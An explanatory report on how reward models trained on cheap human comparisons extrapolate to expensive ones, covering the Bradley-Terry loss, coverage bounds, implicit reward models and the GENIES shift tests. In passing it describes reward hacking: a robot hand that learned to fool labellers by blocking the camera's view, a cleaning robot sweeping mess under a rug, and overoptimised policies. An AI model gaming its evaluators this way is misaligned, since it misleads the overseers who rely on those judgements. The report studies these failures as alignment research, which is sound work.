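# How reward models extrapolate from cheap human comparisons to expensive ones

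## Reward models and the cost of human comparisons

A reward model gives a numerical score to another model's output, with higher scores for better outputs. It learns from comparisons in which a person looks at two outputs for the same prompt, such as two summaries of one article, and picks the better one. Researchers call the model being scored the policy, and they use the scores either to train it or to filter its outputs. Training the policy this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system tries things out and shifts towards whatever earned more reward. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, called RLHF the central method for fine-tuning the leading language models of the time.

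Reward models are used because a policy produces far more output than people can review. Leike, Krueger and colleagues pointed out in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) that a system may need weeks of real-time play to learn a single Atari game, and that giving feedback on every move is usually impractical. Instead, people judge a small part of the output, and a model learns to predict their judgements and scores the rest.

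*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) showed that agents could learn from human judgments of a small fraction of their behaviour. The team trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without giving them access to the true reward. Contractors watched pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the clip in which better things happened, typically taking three to five seconds per pair. For an Atari game, the team collected 5,500 comparisons while the agent played for 50 million timesteps. Each clip covered 25 timesteps, so the contractors saw at most 275,000 timesteps, or about half a per cent of the play. The labour cost roughly 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, and the computing cost 25 dollars.

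The simulated robots needed only 700 comparisons to do nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The researchers also taught one robot to do backflips, a behaviour whose reward is hard to write by hand, using 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The Atari results were more mixed. The agent matched or beat ordinary reinforcement learning on some games, but it never got past the first level of Qbert, and the researchers suspected that short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

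### The training loop

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) applied the method to text. The task was to summarise Reddit posts in fewer than 48 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one).

To start the loop, the researchers sampled two summaries of each post from a pool that included summaries by the current policy, earlier policies and the post's own author. A paid labeller then compared them. Without having seen the post, the labeller first wrote down what each summary seemed to mean, which tended to expose ambiguities. The labeller then marked on a nine-point scale which summary was better and how confident they were.

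To build the reward model, the researchers next took a language model that could already summarise, added a layer that outputs a single number, and trained the whole model until the summaries labellers had chosen tended to score higher than the ones they had rejected.

The last step uses the scores, commonly in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates a summary, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy towards summaries that score higher. Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a penalty for drifting too far from the starting policy, partly to keep the policy from producing kinds of text that the reward model had not encountered in training. The other method, best-of-n, samples n outputs, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score, without training the policy further. The team tried values of n up to 512. New outputs then go back to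 the labellers and the loop repeats. This matters because optimising a policy too hard against a fixed reward model leads to high scores but worse outputs, a failure known as overoptimisation.

The reward model scored far more summaries than people compared. The dataset held 64,832 comparisons, which took thousands of labeller hours. In a single reinforcement-learning run, the reward model scored a million summaries, more than fifteen for every human comparison, and best-of-512 sampling requires 512 scores to produce one summary. The method worked well by the standards of 2020. Labellers preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate human summaries.

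### From comparisons to scores

A comparison records which of two outputs won, whereas training needs a number for each output on its own. The usual bridge is a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns every item a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is written as e raised to a score r, the formula simplifies, as Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives:

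$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(A) - r(B)\big)$$

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. Here z is the difference between two scores, so equal scores give 50%. A reward model that scores A two points above B predicts that people would choose A about 88% of the time, and a four-point difference raises this to 98%. Chess ratings work the same way, using the gap between two players' ratings to estimate who will win.

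The predicted preference depends only on the difference between two scores, so scores of 7 and 5 give the same prediction as scores of 2 and 0. Because adding a constant to every score changes no prediction, the scale has no natural zero. Stiennon and colleagues shifted theirs so that the human-written summaries averaged zero.

To fit the scores, training minimises a loss, a number that measures how badly the model predicted the human choices. For a prompt x, a chosen output c and a rejected output d, the loss is

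$$L = -\log\, \mathrm{sigmoid}\big(r(x, c) - r(x, d)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Suppose again that the model scores A two points above B. If the labeller chose A, the loss is about 0.13 and training changes little. If the labeller chose B, the loss is about 2.13, and training pushes the two scores towards each other with some force. The reward model has no separate entry for each output, however. The same parameters produce every score, so each adjustment also moves the scores of outputs that nobody has compared. All of a reward model's extrapolation happens this way, whether or not anyone intended it.

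The formula also fails to account for labellers' occasional mistakes on easy comparisons, because it implies that the chance of a wrong choice shrinks to zero as the gap in quality grows. Christiano and colleagues allowed for these mistakes by assuming that one answer in ten was a random guess, which caps the predicted agreement at 95%.

A generative reward model is a language model that reads the prompt and the outputs and writes a verdict, with or without its reasoning. Lambert attributes interest in these models to the cost of human preference data.

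Researchers usually evaluate a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the higher score to the output labelled as better. Guessing yields 50%. The highest achievable accuracy is harder to determine because the labels are unreliable. Stiennon and colleagues found that two of their labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons, so a reward model that matched 72% of one labeller's choices would be doing about as well as a second labeller. Taking the majority of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, and the researchers agreed with each other about 95% of the time after discussing cases. Some of that agreement may come from people persuading each other, but it suggests that more effort could often have produced a better judgement. The team still mostly collected one label per comparison so that they could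 cover more comparisons.

### What makes a comparison expensive

A cheap comparison is one that an available person can make quickly and reliably. Speed is the easiest part to measure. In *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), a study of how individual people judge chatbot responses, evaluators took a little under a minute per comparison, and about six minutes when they also explained their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, just to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult query.

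Comparing professional work takes far longer and also requires expertise. In *GDPval*, OpenAI's test of AI models on tasks from 44 occupations, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had people from the relevant occupation compare finished work such as spreadsheets and slide decks. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. Each comparison took over an hour, roughly a thousand times as long as comparing a pair of Atari clips. At that rate, labelling a dataset the size of the Reddit one would take a single expert more than thirty years of full-time work. Even with that much time per comparison, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, about as often as the Reddit labellers did. Agreement is also a weak test of accuracy, since two judges with the same blind spot will agree and both be wrong.

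*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates that an ordinary human comparison costs about $1.30, based on what one earlier project paid crowdworkers. It puts the cost of a comparison generated and labelled by a language model at between one and two cents. A thousand dollars buys 769 human comparisons or, for helpfulness data, nearly 100,000 AI-labelled ones. The researchers trained policies directly on each kind of data, without a separate reward model. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-labelled data did at least as well as the human data. Human data caught up on helpfulness only at $13,000, and only for two of the three model families.

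An AI judge also decided which policies were better, which complicates those results. On small samples of 50 comparisons per task, the judge agreed with each of two human annotators between 66% and 78% of the time. The annotators agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness comparisons and 60% of the summaries. This is reasonable support for using the judge on ordinary chat and summaries, but it doesn't show how well the judge would do on harder material. A developer who replaces human labels with AI labels is in effect training one reward model on another's extrapolations.

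Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, puts a typical contract for human data at around $500,000, with much of the first batches thrown away while the buyer and vendor work out what they want.

Enough money could buy all of these comparisons, but there are others that an unaided person can't make at any price. Casper and colleagues class mistakes from limited time, attention or care as problems that better practice can reduce, along with mistakes from seeing only part of what happened. In their example of a partial view, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp an object, but labellers saw only a flat image, and the hand learned to move between the object and the viewer, which looked the same to them. A second camera angle might have fixed this. But Casper and colleagues consider it a fundamental limit that people evaluate difficult tasks badly even with full information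 and plenty of time. They cite a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which evaluators with unlimited time missed more than half of the critical errors in machine-written summaries.

"Expensive" can therefore mean two things. A comparison may cost too much to collect for every output but not for a few, or no person may be able to make it reliably for any output. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, makes nearly the same distinction between the cost of evaluating a system often and the difficulty of evaluating complex behaviour at all, and gives book summaries, complicated code and weather forecasts as examples.

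When experts can judge some of the outputs, a developer can buy a few hundred expert comparisons and measure the reward model's pairwise accuracy on them. Patwardhan and colleagues did something close to this with an automated grader, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time, five points below the experts' agreement with each other. The developer can also add the expert comparisons to the training data. When nobody can judge the outputs, there are no trustworthy labels to test against or train on. Researchers then have to use stand-ins, such as problems whose answers they know but their labellers don't, and a good result on these is only indirect evidence about the real case.

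Assistance can move a comparison from the second group to the first. Leike and colleagues proposed using agents already trained with reward models to help the user evaluate the next, more capable agent, and then repeating the process. This could let a person make a few comparisons that no one could make before, provided the help is sound. If it is faulty, the person would still produce a label that looks like any other in the dataset.

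The rest of this report is about when judgements learned from cheap comparisons hold for expensive ones. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes an early version of this problem, using the example of a robot that cleans an office. The user wants an office that would still please them after a few hours of close inspection, but nobody can spend hours inspecting after every training attempt, so the robot learns mostly from quick checks, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The two tests probably give the same result for most offices. They give different results when the robot sweeps the mess under the rug, and a reward model built from quick checks alone has no example of that difference to learn from.

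How much this matters depends on how hard outputs are to judge. Leike and colleagues assumed that, for many tasks, judging an output is easy even when producing it is hard. If so, people can directly check most of what they care about and catch the reward model's mistakes before those mistakes cause much damage. If judging is also hard, most of the scores that shape the policy are extrapolations, and there may be nobody who can tell which are wrong.

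## What the labelled comparisons determine about the unlabelled ones

The way a labelled comparison shifts the scores of other outputs is easiest to follow in a linear reward model. Suppose that some fixed procedure turns each output into a list of numbers, called features, and that the score is a weighted sum of them:

$$r(\text{output}) = w \cdot f(\text{output})$$

Here f(output) is the list of features and w is a list of weights, one per feature. The dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts only the weights. Real reward models have much the same form. Stiennon and colleagues added a layer, often called a scoring head, to their language model. Such a layer usually computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's last internal layer, which are known as its hidden representation of the text. The main difference is that training usually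 changes this representation as well as the weights.

The predicted preference between A and B depends only on the difference between their scores, w · (f(A) − f(B)), so the label gives information about the weights only in the direction f(A) − f(B). If A and B are equal on some feature, that feature cancels out, and the comparison gives no evidence about its weight. When both outputs answer the same prompt, anything that depends on the prompt alone also cancels. Adding ten points to every answer to one prompt, and nothing to the answers to another, would not change any prediction about two answers to the same prompt. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt therefore can't determine whether a good poem written for one prompt should score higher than a good proof written for another.

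### Clarity and correctness

Suppose that answers have just two features, clarity and correctness, and that labellers make 1,000 cheap comparisons. In every pair, the better answer is ahead by 1 on both features, so the feature difference is always (1, 1). This could easily happen with simple questions, if people who know the answer also tend to explain it well. The gap in score is then the sum of the two weights. If the labellers pick the better answer 88% of the time, the best-fitting sum is 2.

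The comparisons don't determine how to split the total weight of 2 between clarity and correctness. Weights of (2, 0), which count only clarity, fit as well as (0, 2), which count only correctness, or (1, 1), which count both equally. All of them would also get the same pairwise accuracy on held-out cheap pairs, so the usual test can't distinguish them.

The weights (2, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2) give different predictions when a clear wrong answer is compared with an unclear right one. The feature difference is now (1, −1), so the gap in score is the clarity weight minus the correctness weight. The weights (2, 0) predict that people would prefer the wrong answer 88% of the time, (1, 1) predicts 50%, and (0, 2) predicts 12%. The labelled comparisons don't determine which of these weights is right, or in statistical terms, they don't identify the weights. A well-written mistake is the kind of output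 that takes time or expertise to judge, so labelling only cheap pairs may leave out the evidence needed to predict preferences on expensive ones.

### How well the data cover a new pair

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, put a limit on the error of a linear reward model. They assume that the features are fixed and that the true reward is a weighted sum of them, with weights w\*. Write ŵ for the fitted weights, d for the number of features, n for the number of comparisons and xᵢ for the feature difference in comparison i. With probability at least 1 − δ,

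$$\|\hat w - w^*\|_{\Sigma+\lambda I} \;\le\; C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2 n}+\lambda B^2}, \qquad \Sigma=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

On the right, C is a constant, B is a cap on the length of the weight vector, and λ is any positive number. The quantity γ shrinks as larger score gaps become possible, because a comparison with a nearly certain outcome provides little information.

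The left side is a covariance-weighted norm, which measures the size of a vector v but counts some directions more than others. Its square is vᵀ times the matrix times v. Ignoring λ, this equals the average of (v · xᵢ)² over the training comparisons, so the norm measures the typical error in the predicted score gap on pairs like the training pairs. An error in the weights that doesn't affect any training pair adds nothing to this average, however large the error is.

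For a new pair with feature difference z, a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz) limits the error in the predicted gap to the left side of the bound times the size of z under the inverse matrix. Taking the inverse reverses the emphasis, so z counts as large when it points where few training differences pointed. With λ set to 1/n, the product simplifies to a factor that doesn't depend on n, multiplied by the square root of

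$$u^2(z)=z^\top A^{-1}z, \qquad A=I+\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

The identity matrix I comes from a regulariser of 1, a mild penalty that pulls the weights towards zero. I'll call u² the squared uncertainty of the new pair.

In the example, the squared uncertainty is 2/2001, or about 0.001, for a pair like the training pairs. For the conflicting pair it is 2, the same as before any labelling. A million more cheap comparisons would bring the first figure closer to zero but leave the second at 2. Twenty expensive comparisons of conflicting pairs would reduce the second to 2/41, or about 0.05.

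In these figures, all comparisons count equally. The full logistic calculation weights each one by p(1 − p), where p is the predicted chance that A wins, and this weight is at most 1/4. With these weights, twenty conflicting pairs with evenly split outcomes would cut the uncertainty to 2/11 instead of 2/41, and the cheap pairs would still contribute nothing.

The formula for u² uses only features, so a developer could calculate coverage before paying for any labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that one could choose the worst-covered pair to label next. But the formula treats mistaken labels the same as correct ones. If the labellers of the 20 expensive pairs mistakenly prefer clear but wrong answers, the model will end up with something like (2, 0), and its calculated uncertainty will be just as low.

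Poor coverage does more damage when a policy is optimised for high scores, because some outputs score highly by mistake. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four possible outputs in which choosing the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of true reward on average, however many comparisons there are. If the policy instead uses a pessimistic score, which subtracts an allowance for uncertainty, the loss shrinks towards zero as comparisons accumulate. Their simulations, with 10 to 500 comparisons, showed the same difference between the two policies. The policy that used the unadjusted scores continued to perform poorly even though the weights converged under the covariance-weighted norm.

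### What breaks the ties

A trained reward model does score the clear wrong answer, so something besides the comparisons must determine how the total is split between the two weights. One candidate is a regularisation penalty on the sum of the squared weights. That sum is 2 for (1, 1) and 4 for either of the lopsided choices, so the penalty favours (1, 1) and a prediction of 50%. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero reaches the same weights without a penalty, because every step adds or subtracts a multiple of the training difference (1, 1).

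The result depends on how strongly each feature varies, though. Suppose that the representation encodes correctness at half the scale, so that the training difference is (1, 0.5). Gradient descent then arrives at weights of (1.6, 0.8), which fit the cheap pairs as well as before but predict that people would prefer the clear wrong answer 77% of the time. At a tenth of the scale, the prediction is 88%, and the model almost ignores correctness. No label has changed. For a real reward model, the features and their scales come largely from pretraining, the earlier stage in which the language model learned to predict text. (Pretraining can also tilt scores towards text that resembles its own data, which the next section takes up.)

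Architecture matters as well. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two kinds of reward model that share the same starting model, data and loss. An explicit reward model has a scoring head. An implicit one has no head and takes its score from the probability that the language model gives to the text:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

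Here π is the model being trained, π_ref is the model it started from, and β is a fixed scale. An answer's score is high if training has made it more probable. Direct preference optimisation, a popular alternative to RLHF, trains a policy with this formula and so produces an implicit reward model.

For an explicit model with fixed features, one small training step on a chosen output c and a rejected output d changes the score of a new output by

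$$\Delta r(\text{new})=\eta\, g\; f(\text{new})\cdot\big(f(c)-f(d)\big)$$

where η is the step size and g is the probability the model had given to the wrong outcome. The new output's score rises if its features line up better with those of the chosen output than with those of the rejected one. Hidden representations reflect meaning to a fair extent, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer should rise with it.

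How an implicit model extrapolates also depends on the particular tokens in the labelled answers. The language model has a separate list of weights for each token, so when answers are a single token long, training on a comparison of "yes" with "no" adjusts only those two lists and leaves the gap between "agreed" and "disagreed" unchanged. Razin and colleagues prove that, with fixed hidden representations, an implicit model's accuracy on tokens absent from training stays at 50% however long it trains, whereas an explicit model can rank those tokens correctly if the representations separate good from bad. With longer answers, training an implicit model can even lower the score of a paraphrase of the chosen answer.

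To test this, the team wrote four answers expressing agreement with a statement and four expressing disagreement, and trained four small language models in both ways to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model ranked the original answers perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed at 100% and the implicit ones fell to about 2%, far below chance. The researchers then trained six models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on larger datasets, with these average accuracies:

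| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Same chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths set | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The scoring head helped most when the wording changed. When models trained on chat had to judge maths and code, the implicit reward models did ten points better than those with a scoring head, and Razin and colleagues don't determine why. Expensive comparisons often differ from cheap ones in subject as well as wording, so these results don't show that a scoring head is the better choice for them.

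The experiments count against one rival explanation, that implicit models do worse because they must learn to write good answers as well as recognise them. The team trained both implicit and explicit models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, the implicit models reached 99.3% accuracy and the explicit models 98.0%, even though the implicit models generated no correct routes.

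### Protecting what pretraining learned

If extrapolation depends so heavily on pretrained features, training on comparisons could damage it by distorting those features. A new scoring head starts with random weights, so early training updates can disturb features that were useful for text unlike the training data. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, tried to prevent this by keeping the part of the language model that predicts text alongside the scoring head, with both using the same hidden representation. They trained the model, without extra data, on a weighted average of the usual comparison loss and a text-generation loss. In the simplest version, the text-generation loss rewards the model for giving high probability to the answers that labellers chose.

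The team trained reward models from a language model with 2 billion parameters, using either 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons. They tested the reward models on held-out comparisons from the same source and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. For contrast, they trained only a head on top of the frozen pretrained features.

| Method | Same source, 40,000 | Same source, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 |
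|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen features | 63.9% | 63.8% | 68.6% | 66.4% |
| Ordinary training | 68.8% | 72.1% | 70.3% | 73.4% |
| With text-generation loss | 71.5% | 73.2% | 78.7% | 79.8% |

The extra loss helped far more on the separate test than on familiar data. With it, 40,000 comparisons gave better results on HHH-Alignment than 400,000 did without it. The model with frozen features did worst, and ten times as many comparisons didn't improve it. So the pretrained features weren't good enough without further training, and the model did best when training could change them but the extra loss discouraged large changes.

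On the harder chat comparisons in RewardBench, a public collection of tests for reward models, the method raised the 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy only from 38% to 42%, which is still worse than guessing. A model that relies on surface qualities would score this low when those qualities favor the worse response, though the accuracy figure alone can't confirm the cause. The largest model Yang and colleagues trained had 8 billion parameters.

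### Who is compared with whom

Labelled comparisons can also determine how the model ranks unlabelled pairs. Scores are numbers, so if A scores above B and B above C, then A must score above C. If labels put A two points above B and B two points above C, the model will predict that people prefer A to C about 98% of the time, even if nobody has compared them. It cannot represent people who prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

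We can isolate this effect by giving every output its own feature, so that no two outputs share one. The comparisons then form a graph, with outputs as points and a line between any two that someone has compared. Zhu and colleagues note that when the graph is connected, the data can determine every score up to a shared constant. If the graph is in separate pieces, the data cannot determine the difference between scores in different pieces. When errors are independent, the squared uncertainties along a path add up, so a path of three equally uncertain comparisons has three times the squared uncertainty of a single one. A second, separate path of the same length halves the squared uncertainty.

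In principle, a series of cheap comparisons could settle an expensive one. People who can't compare A with D directly might manage to compare A with B, B with C and C with D. This works only if each comparison measures the intended quality. If labellers favour the clearer answer at every step, the series produces a high-confidence ranking of A and D by clarity.

Reward-model datasets are usually too sparse for paths like this. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts them with Chatbot Arena, where people made more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 chatbots, an average of over 26,000 per chatbot. In a typical reward-model dataset, each output appears in only one comparison, so the graph is mostly isolated pairs, and predictions about unlabelled comparisons depend almost entirely on features the outputs share.

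Sun and colleagues also tried comparing answers to different prompts. They used an existing reward model in place of human labellers and treated its scores as the gold reward when evaluating the results. With 40,000 comparisons, pairs drawn from different prompts produced better reward models than pairs from the same prompt. The advantage was largest when answers to the same prompt were of similar quality, and it faded when the same-prompt pairs combined the best of ten answers with the worst. Coverage plausibly explains this, because similar answers have small feature differences, and halving a difference cuts its contribution to the matrix A to a quarter. The result may not hold for human labellers, because a reward model can score any two texts on one scale, while a person may have no stable opinion about whether a recipe is better than a proof.

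*Reward Generalization in RLHF* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) combines both routes in a single network. Some links in the network are human comparisons, and others join outputs whose scores tend to move together because of pretraining and architecture, such as two answers with similar meanings. To predict a preference between two new outputs, one might follow a similarity link from the first to a labelled output, a human comparison from there to another labelled output, and a similarity link from that one to the second new output. The paper measures how well a reward model will generalise by the average uncertainty of such paths. It assumes that a trained reward model makes roughly the best possible use of every path, which is a strong assumption about a neural network.

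The framework allows a comparison between two ways of generating answers for labelling. The ordinary way generates each answer independently, while the alternative generates them as a tree, so that several answers share an opening and then diverge. In theory, branching does better when the task is diverse and the similarity links are quite uncertain. When the links are nearly certain, independent answers do better on diverse tasks. On less diverse tasks, the two methods become equivalent as datasets grow. Nobody has measured the links for a real model, so a developer can't use the theory to predict which case applies.

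In experiments by Qiu and colleagues, policies trained with branching data won 74% of the match-ups on conversation, 63% on school maths and 58% on dialogue summaries, an average of 65%. The team collected about 20,000 comparisons for each task and trained 7-billion-parameter policies against the resulting reward models. Branching also gave labellers about a fifth less text to read, because they could skip the shared openings. GPT-4 supplied the preference labels and judged the match-ups, so the win rates partly reflect how well each policy learned GPT-4's preferences, although the team reports the same conclusion from a check against ground-truth labels.

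### Where the linear picture fails

A deep network's features change during training. For a single small training step, a version of the linear picture still holds if we replace an output's features with its gradient, which lists how much its score would change if each parameter changed slightly. Training on a comparison changes a new output's score to the extent that the comparison's gradient aligns with the output's. But the gradients also change during training, so a pair that looked well covered at the start may not be well covered at the end.

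Zhu and colleagues' bound is weaker for nonlinear rewards because it gains a term that depends on how sharply the score function curves and doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate. They leave removing this term as an open problem. Even the linear bound is too loose to give a usable number, because its factor 1/γ is already about 150 when the largest possible score is 5.

Sun and colleagues prove that the error of a neural network that takes fixed features as input does go to zero with enough data, but the rate depends heavily on the number of features. With 2,000 features and a moderately smooth reward, a millionfold increase in comparisons would reduce the main power-law term by only a few per cent. The result also concerns average error on pairs like the training pairs, so it does not limit the error on a conflicting pair that is missing from the training data.

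An advantage of flexible features is that the network can learn one for correctness if pretraining didn't supply it in usable form. But flexibility also makes the 20 expensive comparisons in the example weaker evidence about how the model will judge other pairs. In a model with only two weights, those comparisons determine the prediction for every conflicting pair. A network with billions of parameters could fit the same 20 labels using some peculiarity of those answers, and on other pairs still give higher scores to answers that are clear but wrong. Checking for this would require additional expensive comparisons held out of training.

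## Transfer to new people, topics and kinds of error

A change of labeller is the mildest distribution shift for a reward model. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested its effect with a team of about 40 contractors. They divided the contractors into five groups, trained a reward model on the comparisons of four groups, and measured its pairwise accuracy on the fifth. They held out each group in turn and used three random seeds. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by labellers in their training groups and 69.6% of those made by held-out labellers.

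A loss of under three points is small, particularly since the labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. The reward models had evidently learned something the labellers shared. But the labellers already had a lot in common, because the team had picked them using a screening test, given them the same detailed instructions and answered their questions in one chat room. The people who use a model may be much less alike.

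Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, used American opinion surveys to compare seven open reward models with a wider range of people. Elle had each model score every possible answer to a survey question, turned the scores into probabilities, and compared these with the answers of 60 demographic groups. The models mostly matched the same groups well and the same groups badly, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. They came closest to people from the American South with less formal education. Prompting the models to take a particular group's point of view didn't overcome the differences. The seven models date from around 2023, and reward models aren't usually asked to score multiple-choice survey answers. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that the 69.6% applies to people in general.

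### New topics and deliberate traps

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, ran the most direct early test of larger shifts. To stand in for outputs that nobody can judge, they built 69 shifts in which the test data differ sharply from the training data but the right answers are known. Each shift has a source dataset for training and a target dataset for testing, and each example is an instruction with a better and a worse response. ChatGPT wrote all or part of most of the datasets. A student who checked samples from seven of them agreed with 94% of the labels on average.

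Some shifts are "extreme", meaning that they greatly change the topic, format or difficulty but don't target a particular mistake. A model might be trained on Python programming and tested on US history, or trained on English and tested on Spanish. Other shifts are "probing", meaning that the researchers built them to expose one specific error. In one of these, the better response is always shorter in training and always longer in the test.

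A low score on the target could mean that the model learned the wrong thing from the source, or that it knows too little about the target to do any better. To separate the two, Clymer and colleagues defined elicitation as

$$\text{elicitation}=\frac{\text{accuracy on the target after training on the source}}{\text{accuracy on the target after training on the target}}$$

The denominator was the best result from several training methods. If the target contained a giveaway pattern, this result came from a version without it.

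The main reward model was LLaMA-30B, a language model with roughly 30 billion parameters, fine-tuned on about 650 comparisons at a time. After training on Python, it reached 84% accuracy on US history. Elicitation is this accuracy divided by the accuracy from training on the target topic itself. It was 87% here, so training on US history would have given about 97%. Elicitation doesn't subtract chance, so random guessing would score about 52% in this case. Training on ordinary Python also transferred to an invented version of Python with altered syntax, with 96% elicitation.

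The probing shifts went much worse. One target dataset contains prompts that offer a reward for disobeying them. A simplified example asks for the name of an animal that barks, forbids capital letters, and mentions that an answer in capitals would earn $100. LLaMA-30B had trained on general instructions and exam questions, and it preferred blatantly disobedient responses to prompts like this. Models that had trained on the sources of the extreme shifts made similar errors:

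| Trained on | Tested on | Accuracy | Accuracy if trained on the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Ignoring rewards for disobedience | 46% | 92% |
| US history | Requests for unhelpful answers | 12% | 100% |
| Python | Requests for wrong answers | 42% | 95% |
| Python | Common misconceptions | 59% | 94% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Questions with a tempting wrong answer | 13% | 100% |
| Visual pattern puzzles | Not echoing a user's mistake | 94% | 97% |

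Accuracies of 12% and 13% are far below chance, so the model distinguished the two responses but consistently scored the wrong one higher. Following the instruction and giving a helpful answer go together in the US history data, as clarity and correctness did in the earlier example. When an instruction asks for an unhelpful answer, the model still scores the helpful one higher.

The table also shows that a good result on one shift guarantees little about another. A developer who saw only the 84% on US history might conclude that the Python-trained model had learned to judge whether a response follows its instruction. But the same kind of training left the model below chance when the instruction was to answer wrongly.

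### The pull of predictable text

Across all 69 shifts, LLaMA-30B averaged 66% accuracy. Clymer and colleagues compared it with a rule that needs no comparisons and picks the response to which the original language model assigns the higher probability, averaged over its tokens. The reward model agreed with this rule on 70% of the test pairs, more often than it chose the correct response. It also tended to do badly on the same target datasets as the rule, with a correlation of 0.7.

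This is odd, because nothing in the reward model's design favours predictable text, and swapping all the labels would have reversed its preferences.

One explanation is that the reward model learned in training to favor predictable responses. A question has many wrong answers and few right ones, so good responses are often more predictable. In the source data, the more predictable response was the better one 78% of the time for the extreme shifts and 67% for the probing ones.

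Clymer and colleagues doubt this explanation for two reasons. First, if the models had learned to use predictability as a cue, they should have relied on it most after training on datasets where it worked best. But the overlap between their mistakes and the rule's was only weakly correlated (0.2) with how well the rule worked on the training data. Second, the team trained models on datasets where the rule was wrong more often than right. These models should have learned to prefer unpredictable responses, and so to succeed where the rule fails, but their accuracy showed no relationship to the rule's. The second test is weaker because many of those datasets were narrow, so a model could have relied on another cue, such as a phrase that all the better responses contained.

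Their alternative explanation is that features common in pretraining text, which might include an agreeable, helpful manner, are more salient to the model. Training would pick up these features first. They would tend to appear in predictable text, but the model would not be responding to predictability itself. Clymer and colleagues call their evidence for this weak. The explanation does fit the behaviour of a linear reward model, in which a feature that pretraining encodes at a larger scale gets more of the weight.

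### Bigger models, better methods and a few extra labels

The researchers repeated the tests on models with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. On the extreme shifts, larger models generalised better, and they improved faster than the predictability rule did. On the probing shifts there was no improvement on average. Larger models' mistakes also overlapped more with the rule's, which is the opposite of what one would hope for if scale helped a model see past superficial features. (There is more evidence on size than this one study, and it comes up later.)

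Shifts that were hard for a small model were usually hard for a large one too. Accuracies across the 69 shifts correlated at 0.90 between the 7- and 30-billion-parameter models. A developer could therefore have found most of these failures with less compute by testing a smaller model, although the models in the study differ in size by only a factor of ten.

Clymer and colleagues assembled a benchmark of 15 shifts to compare methods. They scored each method by its gain over the predictability rule, again divided by the accuracy the model could reach when trained on the target. Ordinary fine-tuning gained 4%, and the best method, mass mean shift, gained 12%. A method that matched target training on every shift would have gained about 48%. Mass mean shift takes the model's average internal activity on the better responses, subtracts the average on the worse ones, and uses the resulting direction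 to score new responses. It was still near or below chance on 6 of the 15 shifts. Clymer and colleagues deliberately chose shifts on which ordinary fine-tuning does badly, so these figures aren't estimates of how often a reward model fails in normal use.

Accuracy within a single dataset would have been a poor guide for choosing between the methods. When the training and test examples came from the same dataset, fine-tuning averaged 94% and mass mean shift only 86%.

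Adding a few target examples to the training data often worked better than a cleverer method. On one of the tests of agreeing with the user, replacing 6 of the 650 training comparisons with target examples raised accuracy greatly. The preference for short responses was harder to remove and persisted even when a tenth of the training data contradicted it. The researchers suspect that the model memorised the exceptions instead of unlearning the rule. These results are encouraging for anyone who can collect a few expensive comparisons, but the approach requires knowing which error to target and labelling the examples correctly.

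### What newer reward models respond to

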